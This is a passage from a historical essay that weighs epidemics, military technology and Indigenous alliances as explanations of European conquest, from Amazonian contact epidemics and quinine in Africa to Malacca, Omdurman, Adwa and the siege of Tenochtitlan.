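Genetic evidence confirms the collapse but doesn't settle its size. Collen and colleagues describe a study of 200 ancient and modern mitochondrial genomes in which the effective number of women fell by about half around 500 years ago. Effective population size is the number of breeding individuals that would account for the observed genetic variety. It is usually much smaller than the actual population and may barely change during a short crash, so it could fall by half while the actual population fell by nine-tenths. Regional estimates range from 57 per cent among the Tsimshian of the Pacific Northwest to 94 per cent among the Mixe of Mexico and 96 per cent among the Huilliche and Pehuenche of southern Chile. The last figure counts against the view that disease decided who ruled, because these groups are related to the Mapuche, who kept the Spanish out for centuries.

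### Epidemics in the Amazon since 1875

Nobody kept proper records of deaths in the Americas in the 1520s, but outsiders have observed many first contacts since then. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The diseases named most often in the records were measles, influenza and malaria.

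The median epidemic struck a population of 180 and killed 32 people, or 18 per cent, within a year. The average death rate was 25 per cent, and rates in individual epidemics ranged from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent. Outsiders may have been more likely to record the worst outbreaks, but the 30 per cent death rate that historians often assume for a single epidemic still looks reasonable given these figures.

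Death rates then fell quickly. In Walker and colleagues' fitted curve, the expected death rate is 26 per cent at first peaceful contact and halves about every 19 years. Among the Kayapó, the only people with enough records to follow separately, it halved in less than six years. Epidemics also became less frequent. Time since contact explains only about a fifth of the variation between epidemics, so the curve predicts individual outbreaks poorly. The rapid decline still makes inherited weakness an unlikely main cause of the early deaths, because a population's genes could not have changed that much in one generation. Walker and colleagues attribute the decline to acquired immunity and better health care, but cannot separate their effects.

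Hill, an anthropologist, was present soon after several of these contacts, and his observations suggest that care greatly improved survival. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics when colds turned into pneumonia, and one person died. A family of missionaries cared continuously for another Ache group of 35 after 1979, and none died as a result of contact. Missionaries looked after the Yora of Peru for up to six months, but dozens of Yora died within weeks after the missionaries went on leave.

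None of these deaths would have happened without germs, but groups with the same lack of prior exposure could suffer almost no deaths or dozens. The comparison is an imperfect guide to the sixteenth century, when nobody had antibiotics. People then could still get food, water and nursing in principle, but conquest often took these away.

The Amazonian peoples also recovered fast. Within a decade of contact their numbers were growing by nearly 4 per cent a year on average, partly because most survivors were adults who could have children. Even groups of about 50 people had a reasonable chance of surviving. So an epidemic that killed a quarter of a people did not mean the rest would disappear, and historians still have to explain why so many populations in the colonial Americas shrank for a century or more.

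### What war, hunger and forced labour added

Jones argues that colonisation made people more vulnerable to disease. He accepts that infections had a dominant role, but attributes much of the damage to conditions that commonly make epidemics worse, such as hunger, overwork, crowding and displacement. Supposedly resistant populations died at similar rates when they lived in similar conditions. During the American Civil War, smallpox killed nearly 40 per cent of the Union soldiers who caught it. Four-fifths of the English colonists at Jamestown died between 1607 and 1625, weakened by malnutrition and despair.

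He also compares neighbouring peoples. Hawaiians suffered more than Samoans, which the physician Stephen Kunitz attributed to differences in how colonisers seized land. The Maya of Lamanai, whom Spain controlled closely, had higher mortality than the more isolated Maya of Tipu. The Peruvian region of Huamanga lost only 20 per cent of its people between 1532 and 1570, partly because of its high altitude, high birth rate and shrewd politics. These contrasts are hard to explain by lack of exposure alone.

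Colonial rule also helped infections spread. From the 1570s in the Andes and the 1590s in Mexico, Spanish officials moved scattered families into compact towns, where diseases could spread more easily. Forced labour brought together workers from many villages, who sometimes carried infections home. Origins recounts that skeletons from Florida's missions show people eating more maize and less meat as contagious diseases increased.

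The Cherokee suffered a disease catastrophe that was not a virgin-soil epidemic, since by 1838 they had lived with Eurasian diseases for about three centuries. When the United States held them in camps and forced them west on the Trail of Tears, about a quarter died, many from dysentery, fevers and whooping cough. On Rapa Nui (Easter Island), slavery and disease came together in the 1860s, when Peruvian slavers raided the island and returning captives brought smallpox. That disaster is well documented, but *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* reports no genetic evidence for the famous story that the islanders caused their own collapse in the 1600s.

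*Beyond Germs* (edited by Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, 2015) develops this criticism for North America. It argues that blaming germs excuses Europeans for an enormous number of deaths. *Germs, Genocides, and America's Indigenous Peoples* (Edwards and Kelton, 2020) takes the moral argument further. It holds colonisers responsible for conditions that spread infection, raised mortality and prevented recovery, and rejects using epidemics to deny that genocide took place. Responsibility for such conditions is easier to establish than the intent that genocide requires.

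Some Indigenous scholars object to the theory for the same reason archaeologists disliked Diamond's picture of vanished peoples. Bunk's *The Empire of All Maladies* cites the archaeologist Michael Wilcox, who uses the term "terminal narratives" for histories that dwell on Indigenous death and disappearance.

### A worked example of recovery and repeated epidemics

A simple calculation shows how much recovery between epidemics matters. Suppose an epidemic kills 30 per cent of a hypothetical population every 15 years, ten times in all, and the population grows at a steady yearly rate, *g*, between epidemics. After 150 years, including the growth that follows the last epidemic, the population is (0.7 × (1 + *g*)^15)^10 times its original size.

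| Yearly growth between epidemics | Population remaining after 150 years |
|---|---|
| −1% | 0.6% |
| 0% | 3% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 2.4% | About 100% |

The epidemics are equally deadly in every row, so the whole difference between near-annihilation and a stable population comes from growth in the years between them. Raising growth from 1 to 2 per cent takes only ten more surviving births, or ten fewer ordinary deaths, per thousand people each year, yet it leaves more than four times as many people at the end. Reducing the share killed by each epidemic from 30 to 20 per cent, with growth still at 1 per cent, helps slightly less, leaving 48 per cent of the population.

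This is why lost births matter as much as disease. A colonial regime that takes food, sends men away to work or separates couples could turn a survivable series of epidemics into a collapse without killing many people directly. The Amazonian growth rate of nearly 4 per cent would have more than offset the epidemics in the example. But the example also supports the case that disease decided the outcome, because a population with no epidemics and no growth would have stayed the same size. Koch and colleagues' calculation that eight diseases could remove 95 per cent of a people holds only if nobody replaces the dead between epidemics.

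### The reply from those who put germs first

Few defenders of the disease explanation deny that colonisers did terrible harm. Koch and colleagues include war, slavery and famine in their account and still consider epidemics the main cause of most deaths. They note that epidemics caused some of the hunger, because the sick could not farm. The historian Noble David Cook goes further and argues that it seemed to make no difference which colonial regime people lived under.

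The best evidence for this case comes from places that colonisers did not yet control. John Smith described the New England coast in 1614 as well inhabited. In 1619, after an epidemic and a year before the *Mayflower* arrived, another English captain found some of its settlements empty. Fenn recounts in *The Great Smallpox Epidemic* that in 1792 the British navigator George Vancouver found deserted villages on the Pacific coast, overgrown with weeds and scattered with human bones. Traders had visited both coasts, but no colonial government was taking the inhabitants' land or labour on a large scale.

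Newson adds that poor diet makes measles and many respiratory infections more dangerous but seems to have little effect on smallpox. She thinks nutrition probably made little difference to the first impact of Old World diseases and mattered more once they were established. If she is right, better-fed peoples would still have suffered terribly in the first smallpox epidemics, though they might have recovered sooner.

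The reply refutes any claim that epidemics were deadly only under colonial oppression. It does not support Cook's view that the regime made no difference, and that view is hard to reconcile with the contrasts Jones collected. Jones allows that the very high losses almost everywhere could reflect either a shared vulnerability or a shared experience of hunger and upheaval, and says that both positions are defensible. The first epidemics in the Caribbean raise another difficulty. Collen and colleagues report that a smallpox patient would normally have stopped being infectious before a ship from Europe arrived, so some scholars attribute more of the earliest losses to violence. This is directly relevant to explaining what happened to the Taíno.

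Disease is a weaker explanation of political defeat. Smallpox helped the attackers at Tenochtitlan, but an epidemic helps only an invader who is present and able to take advantage of it.

### The reverse case of tropical Africa

In tropical Africa, disease favoured the people who already lived there. Africans had long exchanged infections with Europe and Asia, so Europeans brought few diseases that were new to most of the continent. Malaria and yellow fever were common in much of West Africa, and adults who had survived them in childhood had some protection. Many people also carried the sickle-cell trait, an inherited defence against malaria. Europeans who arrived as adults usually had neither form of protection. Between 1817 and 1836, nearly half of the British soldiers in Sierra Leone died each year on average, almost all of them from disease.

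Portuguese sailors reached West Africa in the mid-fifteenth century, but for the next four hundred years Europeans there mostly kept to ships, forts and coastal towns. African rulers controlled the interior and set many of the terms of trade. This was partly because several of them commanded large armies, but also because fever made long campaigns and settlement extremely deadly for Europeans.

Quinine reduced the European death toll. French chemists isolated it in 1820 from the bark of the cinchona, a tree native to the Andes. In 1841 a British expedition up the Niger River lost dozens of its roughly 150 European members, mainly to fever. In 1854 William Baikie, a naval surgeon, led another expedition up the river and gave his men quinine to prevent fever. None of the Europeans died. The drug does nothing against yellow fever, but it made travel inland far safer. European states divided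 most of Africa among themselves in the last two decades of the century.

The timing suggests that malaria had helped to hold Europeans back, but quinine spread in the same period as steamboats and fast-loading rifles, so it is hard to credit the drug alone. Conquest also did not always require protection from disease. When France invaded Madagascar in 1895, its troops took the capital even though illness killed more than 5,000 of them, compared with about 25 killed in combat.

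## The case that weapons, ships and military organisation decided it

France won in Madagascar even though disease put it at a disadvantage. Victories like this support the view that weapons, ships and military organisation decided who ruled after contact.

For the Americas, the historian Bret Devereaux makes about the strongest version of this argument. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), he calls the conquest "wildly overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. He thinks any one of steel, horses, ocean-going ships, disciplined infantry formations or germs would probably have been enough. Apart from the ships, these military advantages were ancient, and a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of them. Devereaux therefore expects that whichever Old World farming society first shipped an army to the Americas would have conquered them.

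### What each weapon did in a fight

The historian Matthew Restall considers the steel sword the one Spanish weapon whose value is beyond doubt (passage reproduced in Far Outliers, *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, 2012). It was longer and less brittle than the obsidian (volcanic glass) blades of Mexico, and longer and sharper than the clubs and copper axes of the Andes. A Spaniard could fight for hours, kill many opponents and come away with bruises and light cuts.

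According to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, Spanish steel helmets and mail usually stopped a blow from an Inca club, while quilted Inca armour offered no protection against steel weapons. As a result, usually only the Spanish blows killed. John Guilmartin, a military historian who studied the invasion of Peru, attributed Spanish success to several factors, but he argued that the other advantages took effect only because hand-held cutting and stabbing weapons worked so well.

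Horses made the Spaniards faster, and a rider with a long metal lance could force a path through a crowd of foot soldiers. Townsend (2003) writes in *Burying the White Gods* that three horses could turn a desperate situation into a rout, and that small mounted parties also fed the army by surprising villages and markets. Horses worked best on open ground, and Indigenous fighters twice ambushed and killed more than forty Spaniards in narrow gorges.

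Historians disagree more about crossbows and guns. Townsend notes that both could pierce cotton armour from a distance. Indigenous archers shot six times as fast as a Spaniard with an early handgun, but metal armour stopped most of their arrows. Restall is less impressed by the guns. The harquebus, the usual handgun of the time, needed a support for its barrel, and its powder was hard to keep dry in humid country. A soldier was lucky to fire once before he had to use it as a club or draw his sword. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*) agrees with Restall about swords but thinks he underrates Spanish weaponry in general.

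Guns were scarce. Pizarro had about a dozen. Before his final campaign against Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés counted 86 horsemen, about 700 foot soldiers with swords and shields, and only 118 men with crossbows or harquebuses.

Ships mattered most for the men and supplies they brought. Cortés used small sailing vessels to sink canoes on the lake around Tenochtitlan, but Townsend attaches more importance to the ocean-going ships that reinforced him. Seven arrived in mid-1520, soon after the Aztecs drove him out of the city and killed 400 to 600 of his soldiers. Three more came early in 1521. The Spaniards could replace their losses from ports that the Aztecs could not attack.

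Townsend also counts printing as a military advantage. Europeans had been reading printed reports of the Americas for years before Cortés sailed, while Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, consulted priests and sages from across his realm but learned almost nothing about the strangers.

### How the Mexica judged the difference

Townsend argues that the Mexica, the Nahua people who ruled the Aztec empire from Tenochtitlan, recognised their technical gap with the Spanish almost at once and tried to close it. She finds little evidence that they seriously believed Cortés was a returning god, though many popular histories say that this belief made them lose their nerve and explains the fall of Mexico.

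The Mexica used captured lances and made extra-long spears to bring down riders. Their canoe crews learned to zigzag so that gunners could not aim at them. When they captured a cannon, they had neither powder nor trained gunners, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from recovering it. European machines did not always impress them. The Spaniards built a catapult that dropped its stone almost straight down, and Nahua witnesses remembered the Spaniards' quarrel afterwards as comedy.

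In the *Annals of Tlatelolco*, probably written in the 1540s, Nahua writers recalled that their war leaders "were dying from the guns and iron bolts". The *Florentine Codex*, which Nahua scholars compiled with a Spanish friar from the 1550s, includes a long history of the conquest in which the word for iron or metal appears more often than any other.

These writers knew how the war had ended, and hindsight may have made the weapons seem more decisive. Some of the most vivid descriptions of iron come from the first half of the *Codex* narrative, which Townsend herself regards as largely legend. The spears and the sunken cannon are better evidence because they reflect what people did during the war. They show that the Mexica took Spanish technology seriously, but not that it was enough to defeat them.

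Townsend believes Spanish technology was enough in the long run. She argues that if Cortés had failed, another expedition would soon have succeeded. She accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without Indigenous allies, but thinks their technology kept those allies on their side. Restall disagrees, giving disease and Indigenous disunity equal weight with steel. He says an expedition would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing, and notes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones.

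Both could be right, because a single expedition can be likely to fail even when repeated attempts are likely to succeed. Suppose each expedition had a one-in-four chance of success. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76 per cent. Spain could fail several times and still win, because a single loss would end the Aztec state. This reasoning works less well if defenders learn from each attack, as the Mapuche did.

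### Albuquerque and the ports of the Indian Ocean

Around the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese met people who already had steel, horses and most of the same diseases. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, report that the Portuguese in India repeatedly pointed out the contrast with America. A party the size of Pizarro's could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire, which ruled much of India from the sixteenth century.

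The Portuguese advantage was at sea. Their ships carried heavy guns that could smash a hull from a distance, and in 1500 the king ordered his commander to fight with artillery and avoid close combat. Two years later, 18 Portuguese ships met about 90 Indian vessels off the Malabar Coast in south-west India. The Portuguese sailed through the Indian fleet in a line, firing heavy guns at the waterline and lighter ones at the masts and crowded decks, then turned and did it again. The Indian ships had many guns, but the guns were too small to do structural damage. Several Indian ships sank, and the Portuguese escaped almost unharmed.

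Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's Asian possessions from 1509 to 1515, used this sea power to seize ports that controlled the main trade routes. He took Goa on India's west coast in 1510, Malacca on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea in 1511, and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf in 1515. At Goa both sides had artillery.

Albuquerque reached Malacca with about sixteen ships and fewer than 2,000 men. A Portuguese account in *A Momentous Journey* says the defenders had a great deal of artillery, as well as muskets, poisoned arrows and war elephants. The Portuguese had reason to exaggerate, and other evidence suggests that the city's cannons were primitive. World History Encyclopedia's *Portuguese Malacca* reports that the Portuguese burned at least twelve ships in the harbour, then fought for the bridge joining the city's two halves. They captured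 it but withdrew at sunset. For the next assault, EBSCO reports, Albuquerque filled a tall Chinese junk with men, guns and barrels of sand and floated it up to the bridge at high tide. His troops broke through the barricades and took the city despite the sultan's elephants.

Epidemics gave the Portuguese no advantage at Malacca, so its capture is better evidence for the power of ships and guns than the conquest of Mexico is. But Hindu merchants in the city also helped the attackers, so ships and guns alone can't explain the victory. The prize also differed from the one in Mexico, since Albuquerque won a harbour while the sultan escaped with his court to the southern Malay Peninsula.

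The Portuguese kept such places by building low, thick-walled forts with angled bastions. The walls could withstand cannon fire, and the bastions let defenders cover every stretch of wall. Subrahmanyam and Parker call these artillery fortresses the only European military innovation that was useful everywhere. Ships could resupply them, and Asian armies seldom managed to capture them.

Portugal's lead at sea soon shrank. In 1508 an Egyptian and Indian fleet defeated the Portuguese at Chaul, where a large cannon holed the Portuguese commander's ship at the waterline. By 1513 Albuquerque was telling his king that Goa made better iron guns than Germany. Muslim merchants from Kerala armed their own ships and kept trading as far as the Red Sea, despite Portuguese attempts to stop them.

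Buying guns did not guarantee victory either, because their effectiveness depended on the drill and tactics of the people using them. The sultan of Bijapur brought at least 400 heavy pieces of artillery to the Battle of Raichur in 1520 and lost to an army that relied on cavalry, apparently because his gunners could not reload before the horsemen reached them.

### Europeans as guests and petitioners

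Geoffrey Parker, who wrote *Arms and the Asian* with Sanjay Subrahmanyam, is the best-known defender of the idea that a "military revolution" made European expansion possible. The revolution included heavy artillery, new fortresses, gun-carrying ships and volley fire, in which ranks of infantry take turns to shoot and reload. Parker does not claim that these innovations defeated the Aztecs or Incas. He and Subrahmanyam write that in the Americas even a slight military advantage was decisive against technologically isolated societies. In their account, Europeans had no decisive advantage over the strongest Asian states until after about 1650, when wars among themselves had improved their methods further.

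The political scientist J. C. Sharman rejects most of this. He argues in *Myths of military revolution* and in his later book, *Empires of the Weak*, that the armies of Europe's military revolution rarely left Europe. Colonial expeditions were tiny and almost never used massed musketeers protected by pikemen. He thinks Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution because they found local allies and deferred to rulers who were too strong to fight. They often held a coastal trading post only because a local ruler found it useful or did not care about the sea.

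Events in Asia fit this description well. Mughal forces captured the Portuguese settlement at Hughli in Bengal in 1632. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughals in the 1680s, lost, begged the emperor's pardon and paid a fine. Japan confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki. According to HistoryNet, only the greatest European captains of the age, with a full army, could have hoped to win either of Japan's great battles of 1575 and 1600.

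Tonio Andrade, a historian of China, reaches a more mixed verdict. Chinese officials recognised in the 1520s that Portuguese guns were better than their own and had them copied. In Taiwan in 1661–62, the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong, known in the West as Koxinga, drove out the Dutch after a nine-month siege. Andrade found that Dutch musketeers had no advantage over Zheng's well-drilled troops in the field. But Dutch ships could beat Chinese junks in deep water, and the main Dutch fort resisted direct assault. Andrade describes this period as an age of rough parity, which ended when China fell behind between the mid-eighteenth century and the First Opium War of 1839–42.

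Sharman is persuasive about Asia before 1750 but goes too far in treating European military advantages as insignificant. Ships and forts let a few thousand Portuguese survive for generations on coasts where they could not have won a land war. His argument also works less well for later India, where by the 1790s the East India Company's advantage was as much in finance and organisation as in guns. The Company then had more revenue than any other Indian power, largely from its control of Bengal, and it used this money and British sea power to defeat the southern state of Mysore.

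### Hoffman's tournament

The Chinese invented gunpowder, and armies across Eurasia used it with skill, so Europe's eventual lead in the technology needs explaining. Earlier historians credited competition between European states, but in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* the economic historian Philip Hoffman points out that competition alone cannot explain the lead, because India's states competed too. He therefore asks what makes rulers compete in a way that improves weapons.

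In his model, two rulers fight over a prize worth *P*, which could be territory, trade or glory. They choose military efforts *z*₁ and *z*₂, and each unit of effort costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so the first ruler expects to gain

*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁.

He keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to his expected winnings. A small increase in *z*₁ raises his chance of victory at the rate *z*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)². He therefore stops where

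*P* × *z*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₁.

By the same reasoning, the second ruler stops where

*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₂.

Adding the two equations gives *P*/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) = *c*₁ + *c*₂, and so

*z*₁ + *z*₂ = *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Total effort rises with the value of the prize and falls with the cost of fighting. Some invented numbers illustrate how much the balance between the rulers matters.

| Situation | *P* | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | First ruler's effort | Second ruler's effort | Total effort |
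|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rulers | 100 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A prize worth twice as much | 200 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Costs half as high for both | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One ruler with much higher costs | 100 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The weaker ruler in the last row has a 20 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and spends 16 pursuing it, so his expected gain is only 4. Hoffman adds a fixed cost of going to war, such as setting up an army and a tax system. If this cost were 5, the weaker ruler would not fight, and the stronger one would take the prize unopposed. Neither would then have a reason to improve his weapons.

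Gunpowder technology improves through learning by doing. Rulers who spend more on war try more guns, ships and tactics, and some of these work better than the old ones. Their rivals copy the successes, so both sides have them when the next war starts. Hoffman concludes that the technology advances fastest where rulers fight often, spend heavily, rely on gunpowder more than on older weapons and can easily adopt one another's improvements.

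He thinks western Europe met all these conditions for longer than anywhere else. Its rulers were fairly evenly matched. They valued glory and victory over religious enemies, seldom lost their thrones after a defeat, and could raise large sums in taxes and loans. China usually had no equal nearby, and its most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use. Japan's lords fought with guns on a large scale until one family unified the country around 1600 and the wars stopped. Indian rulers fought constantly but found it harder to raise money.

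Scheidel, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, admires the theory but traces part of the difference to geography, because western Europe lay far from the grasslands that nomads attacked from. This helps to explain why Europe's lead came so late, which is an advantage over Diamond's appeal to mountains and peninsulas. Western Europe had always been far from the steppe, but in Hoffman's model that distance could lead to better guns only after guns had arrived.

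The model fits Asia better than the Americas. Rivalry in Europe helps explain the quality of the guns and ships that Albuquerque took to Malacca, and the growing European lead after 1650. It explains much less about hand-to-hand fighting in Peru, where the decisive weapons were ones Eurasian armies had used for centuries.

### Omdurman and Adwa

Europeans conquered 84 per cent of the globe between 1492 and 1914, according to *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a History News Network interview with Hoffman. Most of that expansion came after 1800. Daniel Headrick, a historian of technology, put the European share of the world's land at 35 per cent in 1800 and 67 per cent in 1878.

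Headrick attributes much of the acceleration to industrial technology. Albuquerque's ships had been strongest at sea and along the coast, but steamboats could carry heavy guns far up rivers against the current, as British ones did in China during the First Opium War. Quinine kept more of their crews alive in Africa. From the 1860s, breech-loading rifles let soldiers fire quickly while lying down, and machine guns followed. Railways and telegraphs helped governments supply and direct their armies.

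The battle of Omdurman in Sudan on 2 September 1898 is the standard example of the resulting gap. Herbert Kitchener led about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops, with artillery, Maxim machine guns and river gunboats, against some 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. Many Mahdists charged across open ground with swords and spears. Others had rifles, mostly older models with poor ammunition. More than 10,000 Mahdists died in a few hours, while Kitchener's army lost fewer than 50 men. A Spanish force with steel swords in the 1530s could not have inflicted such losses from hundreds of metres away.

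Yet Ethiopia had defeated a European army two years earlier. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy, which hoped to make his country a protectorate. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, roughly 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, met fewer than 20,000 Italian and Eritrean troops whose columns had become separated in the mountains. The Ethiopians killed about 6,000 of them and captured several thousand more. Unlike the victors at Omdurman, the Ethiopians also lost thousands of their own soldiers. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

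Ethiopia could not have manufactured those rifles in such numbers, but its ruler could pay for them, feed a huge army and keep rival nobles on the same side. European governments and merchants were competing for his favour and his money. Access to European weapons therefore made the gap between armies much narrower than the very wide gap in industry. The military gap could also widen again, as it did when Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied Ethiopia until 1941.

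### From victory in battle to control of a country

The military explanation is strongest in explaining how small forces won battles. Even without an epidemic, it can account for heavily outnumbered Spaniards surviving hand-to-hand fighting, Portuguese victories at sea and the casualties at Omdurman. It can also explain why Europeans were bold in Mexico but polite in Japan.

The military explanation accounts much less well for who kept control. An army that wins a battle must then feed itself, collect taxes and stop the next rebellion, and a few hundred swordsmen cannot do that across an empire. Sharman observes that Europeans have won most of their battles against non-Western opponents but lost most of the wars, and that their empires eventually fell. His critics reply that governments sometimes withdraw for political reasons when they could have gone on fighting, but this also means that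 superior weapons do not determine how long a conquest lasts.

Military technology is worst at explaining whether the conquered people survived. The gap in weapons was far wider at Omdurman than on Hispaniola, where the Spaniards had swords, crossbows, horses and a few clumsy guns. Yet the Sudanese did not come close to annihilation under British rule, though they lost their independence for more than half a century. The Taíno had lost about nine-tenths of their people by 1514, some twenty years after the Spanish began to settle.

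## The case that local allies and political division decided it

In Mexico and Peru, most of the people who fought and worked on the Spanish side were Indigenous. In the opening chapter of *Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007), Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall argue that the Spaniards depended completely on Native warriors, who consistently outnumbered them. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, summarizes his view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war" between Native peoples.

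Spanish conquerors had reason to leave their allies out of their letters to the king. They were claiming offices, pensions and encomiendas, and could expect a greater reward if they seemed to have won alone. Pedro de Alvarado, who invaded Guatemala in 1524, mentioned no allies in his first letter from the campaign. In his second, he noted in parentheses that 5,000 or 6,000 "friendly Indians" accompanied his 250 Spaniards. Indigenous towns later sent their own petitions, in which they had reason to emphasize their part in the conquest. Xochimilco, a city south of Tenochtitlan, claimed to have sent 12,000 men to the siege of the Aztec capital. Oudijk and Restall compare the two kinds of record, but their totals remain rough. Chroniclers often counted captains, each of whom led either 200 or 400 men, so the forty captains from the town of Cempoala could mean 8,000 soldiers or 16,000.

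The local allies had their own aims. Some cities wanted to stop paying tribute to the Aztec empire, and some princes wanted a throne that a relative held. The empire usually left local rulers in place, so a subject city could change sides with its army and government intact. In 1584 the lord of Tepexi, in Puebla, testified that Cortés had given his grandfather a lance, a sword and the title of captain, and that his grandfather had then conquered as many as twenty towns in the Mixtec country before Tenochtitlan fell. The lord had a reason to exaggerate, because he wanted a tax exemption, but some thirty witnesses supported his account.

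According to Gallup-Diaz's (2010) *Review of Indian Conquistadors*, some people on the Spanish side were forced labourers, while others followed their own lords as warriors, porters, cooks and settlers.

### The fall of Tenochtitlan, 1519–1521

| Date | Event | Spaniards with Cortés | Indigenous allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1519 | Landing near modern Veracruz | About 500 | None |
| Summer 1519 | Alliance with Cempoala | About 400 | 2,000 |
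| October 1519 | March from Tlaxcala to Cholula | 300–400 | 10,000 offered |
| May 1520 | Defeat of a rival Spanish force | 266 | 200 |
| 30 June 1520 | Expulsion from Tenochtitlan | About 1,300 | At least 2,000 |
| May–August 1521 | Siege of Tenochtitlan | About 900 | At least 24,000 |

Cortés reached the coast on 22 April 1519 with eleven ships, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*. Cempoala, which paid tribute to the Aztecs, supplied his first warriors. He then marched inland to Tlaxcala, a confederation of four towns that the Aztecs had surrounded but failed to conquer. The Tlaxcalans attacked him, and for about two weeks in September, steel, horses and cannon kept his men alive against far larger forces. Tlaxcala's leaders then decided that he would be more useful as an ally. Disease played no part in the alliance. Weapons made it possible, but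 the Spaniards were wounded and short of food, and could hardly have gone on without Tlaxcala's help.

In October the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés massacre people in Cholula, a neighbouring city that had recently sided with the Aztecs. On 8 November Moctezuma received the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan as guests. In his *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, Cortés claimed that he seized Moctezuma within days and governed through him. Restall doubts that Moctezuma lost control so early. Whenever it happened, the seizure needed surprise and nerve more than numbers, and no epidemic had yet reached the city.

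In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed near Veracruz with about 900 men, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés for disobeying orders. Cortés left the capital, defeated Narváez in May and recruited most of his soldiers. While he was away, Alvarado's men killed unarmed nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés came back with more swords, guns and horses than he had ever had, but he could not hold the city. On 30 June the Mexica trapped his army on the causeway as it fled and killed hundreds of Spaniards and many Tlaxcalans.

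The survivors fought off another Aztec army at Otumba on 7 July and reached Tlaxcala. The Mexica, now under Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac, asked the Tlaxcalans to change sides. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) credits Maxixcatzin, one of Tlaxcala's rulers, with persuading his people to stay loyal. Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed the Spanish force that summer, and neither smallpox nor Spanish weapons prevented it. Its decision to keep the alliance is therefore the clearest evidence that politics decided the war.

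#### Smallpox on both sides

Narváez's fleet had also brought smallpox. McCaa traces its slow spread inland to Tlaxcala and then to Tenochtitlan, which it reached in September or October. *Columbus and COVID-19* (Lovell, 2020) quotes Nahua witnesses who remembered seventy days of plague in the city, with the sick lying "on their beds like corpses". Cuitlahuac died around the beginning of December, after reigning for eighty days.

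The historian Francis Brooks had argued that this outbreak was mild and that a Franciscan legend exaggerated it. McCaa at first had some sympathy for this view but abandoned it after reading the Nahuatl annals, several of which independently record the epidemic and name rulers it killed. He thinks the death rate was well above Europe's but below one half. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who fought for Cortés, put it at more than a quarter and thanked God for removing so many enemy captains.

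But smallpox killed the allies too. Maxixcatzin died of it, as did lords of Chalco, a city that joined the Spanish side. A hypothetical calculation shows why the deaths alone could not have decided the siege. If the epidemic killed a quarter of the Mexica warriors and a quarter of the allied warriors, the ratio between them would not change. Most of the Spaniards had caught smallpox as children, but even if none of them died and the allies fell from 32,000 to 24,000, the Spanish share of the besieging force would rise only from 2.7 to 3.6 per cent.

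Smallpox helped Cortés mainly by killing leaders. New Mexica rulers normally raided subject towns to secure their obedience, but the young Cuauhtemoc, who succeeded Cuitlahuac, had no time to do this. Meanwhile, Cortés won over subject towns one by one. He told the king that peoples whose chiefs had died asked him to name successors, which gave him influence over his allies' governments. Cortés's account flattered him, and the friar Motolinía wrote that smallpox killed mainly children and the poor, while the siege killed the lords. But the annals record the deaths of named rulers, and this evidence is hard to dismiss.

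The allies may also have received better care. The Spaniards understood that patients needed food, water and warmth, though McCaa doesn't know whether they nursed sick Tlaxcalans. In an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99, 6 per cent of the patients who accepted care died, compared with 74 per cent in a settlement that refused it.

#### The siege

On the last day of 1520 Cortés occupied Texcoco, the second city of the Aztec alliance. Prince Ixtlilxochitl supported him there because of a quarrel over the city's throne. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, recalled that they met no resistance partly because many warriors were still too weak from smallpox to fight.

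Cortés based thirteen small sailing ships at Texcoco, planning to use them to control the lake around Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcalan porters carried the timbers over the mountains. In a letter excerpted in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon*, he reported that more than 8,000 local people worked every day for fifty days on a canal to launch the ships. That is at least 400,000 days of work, more than his 900 Spaniards could have done in a year, so he needed Indigenous workers to get this European weapon onto the lake.

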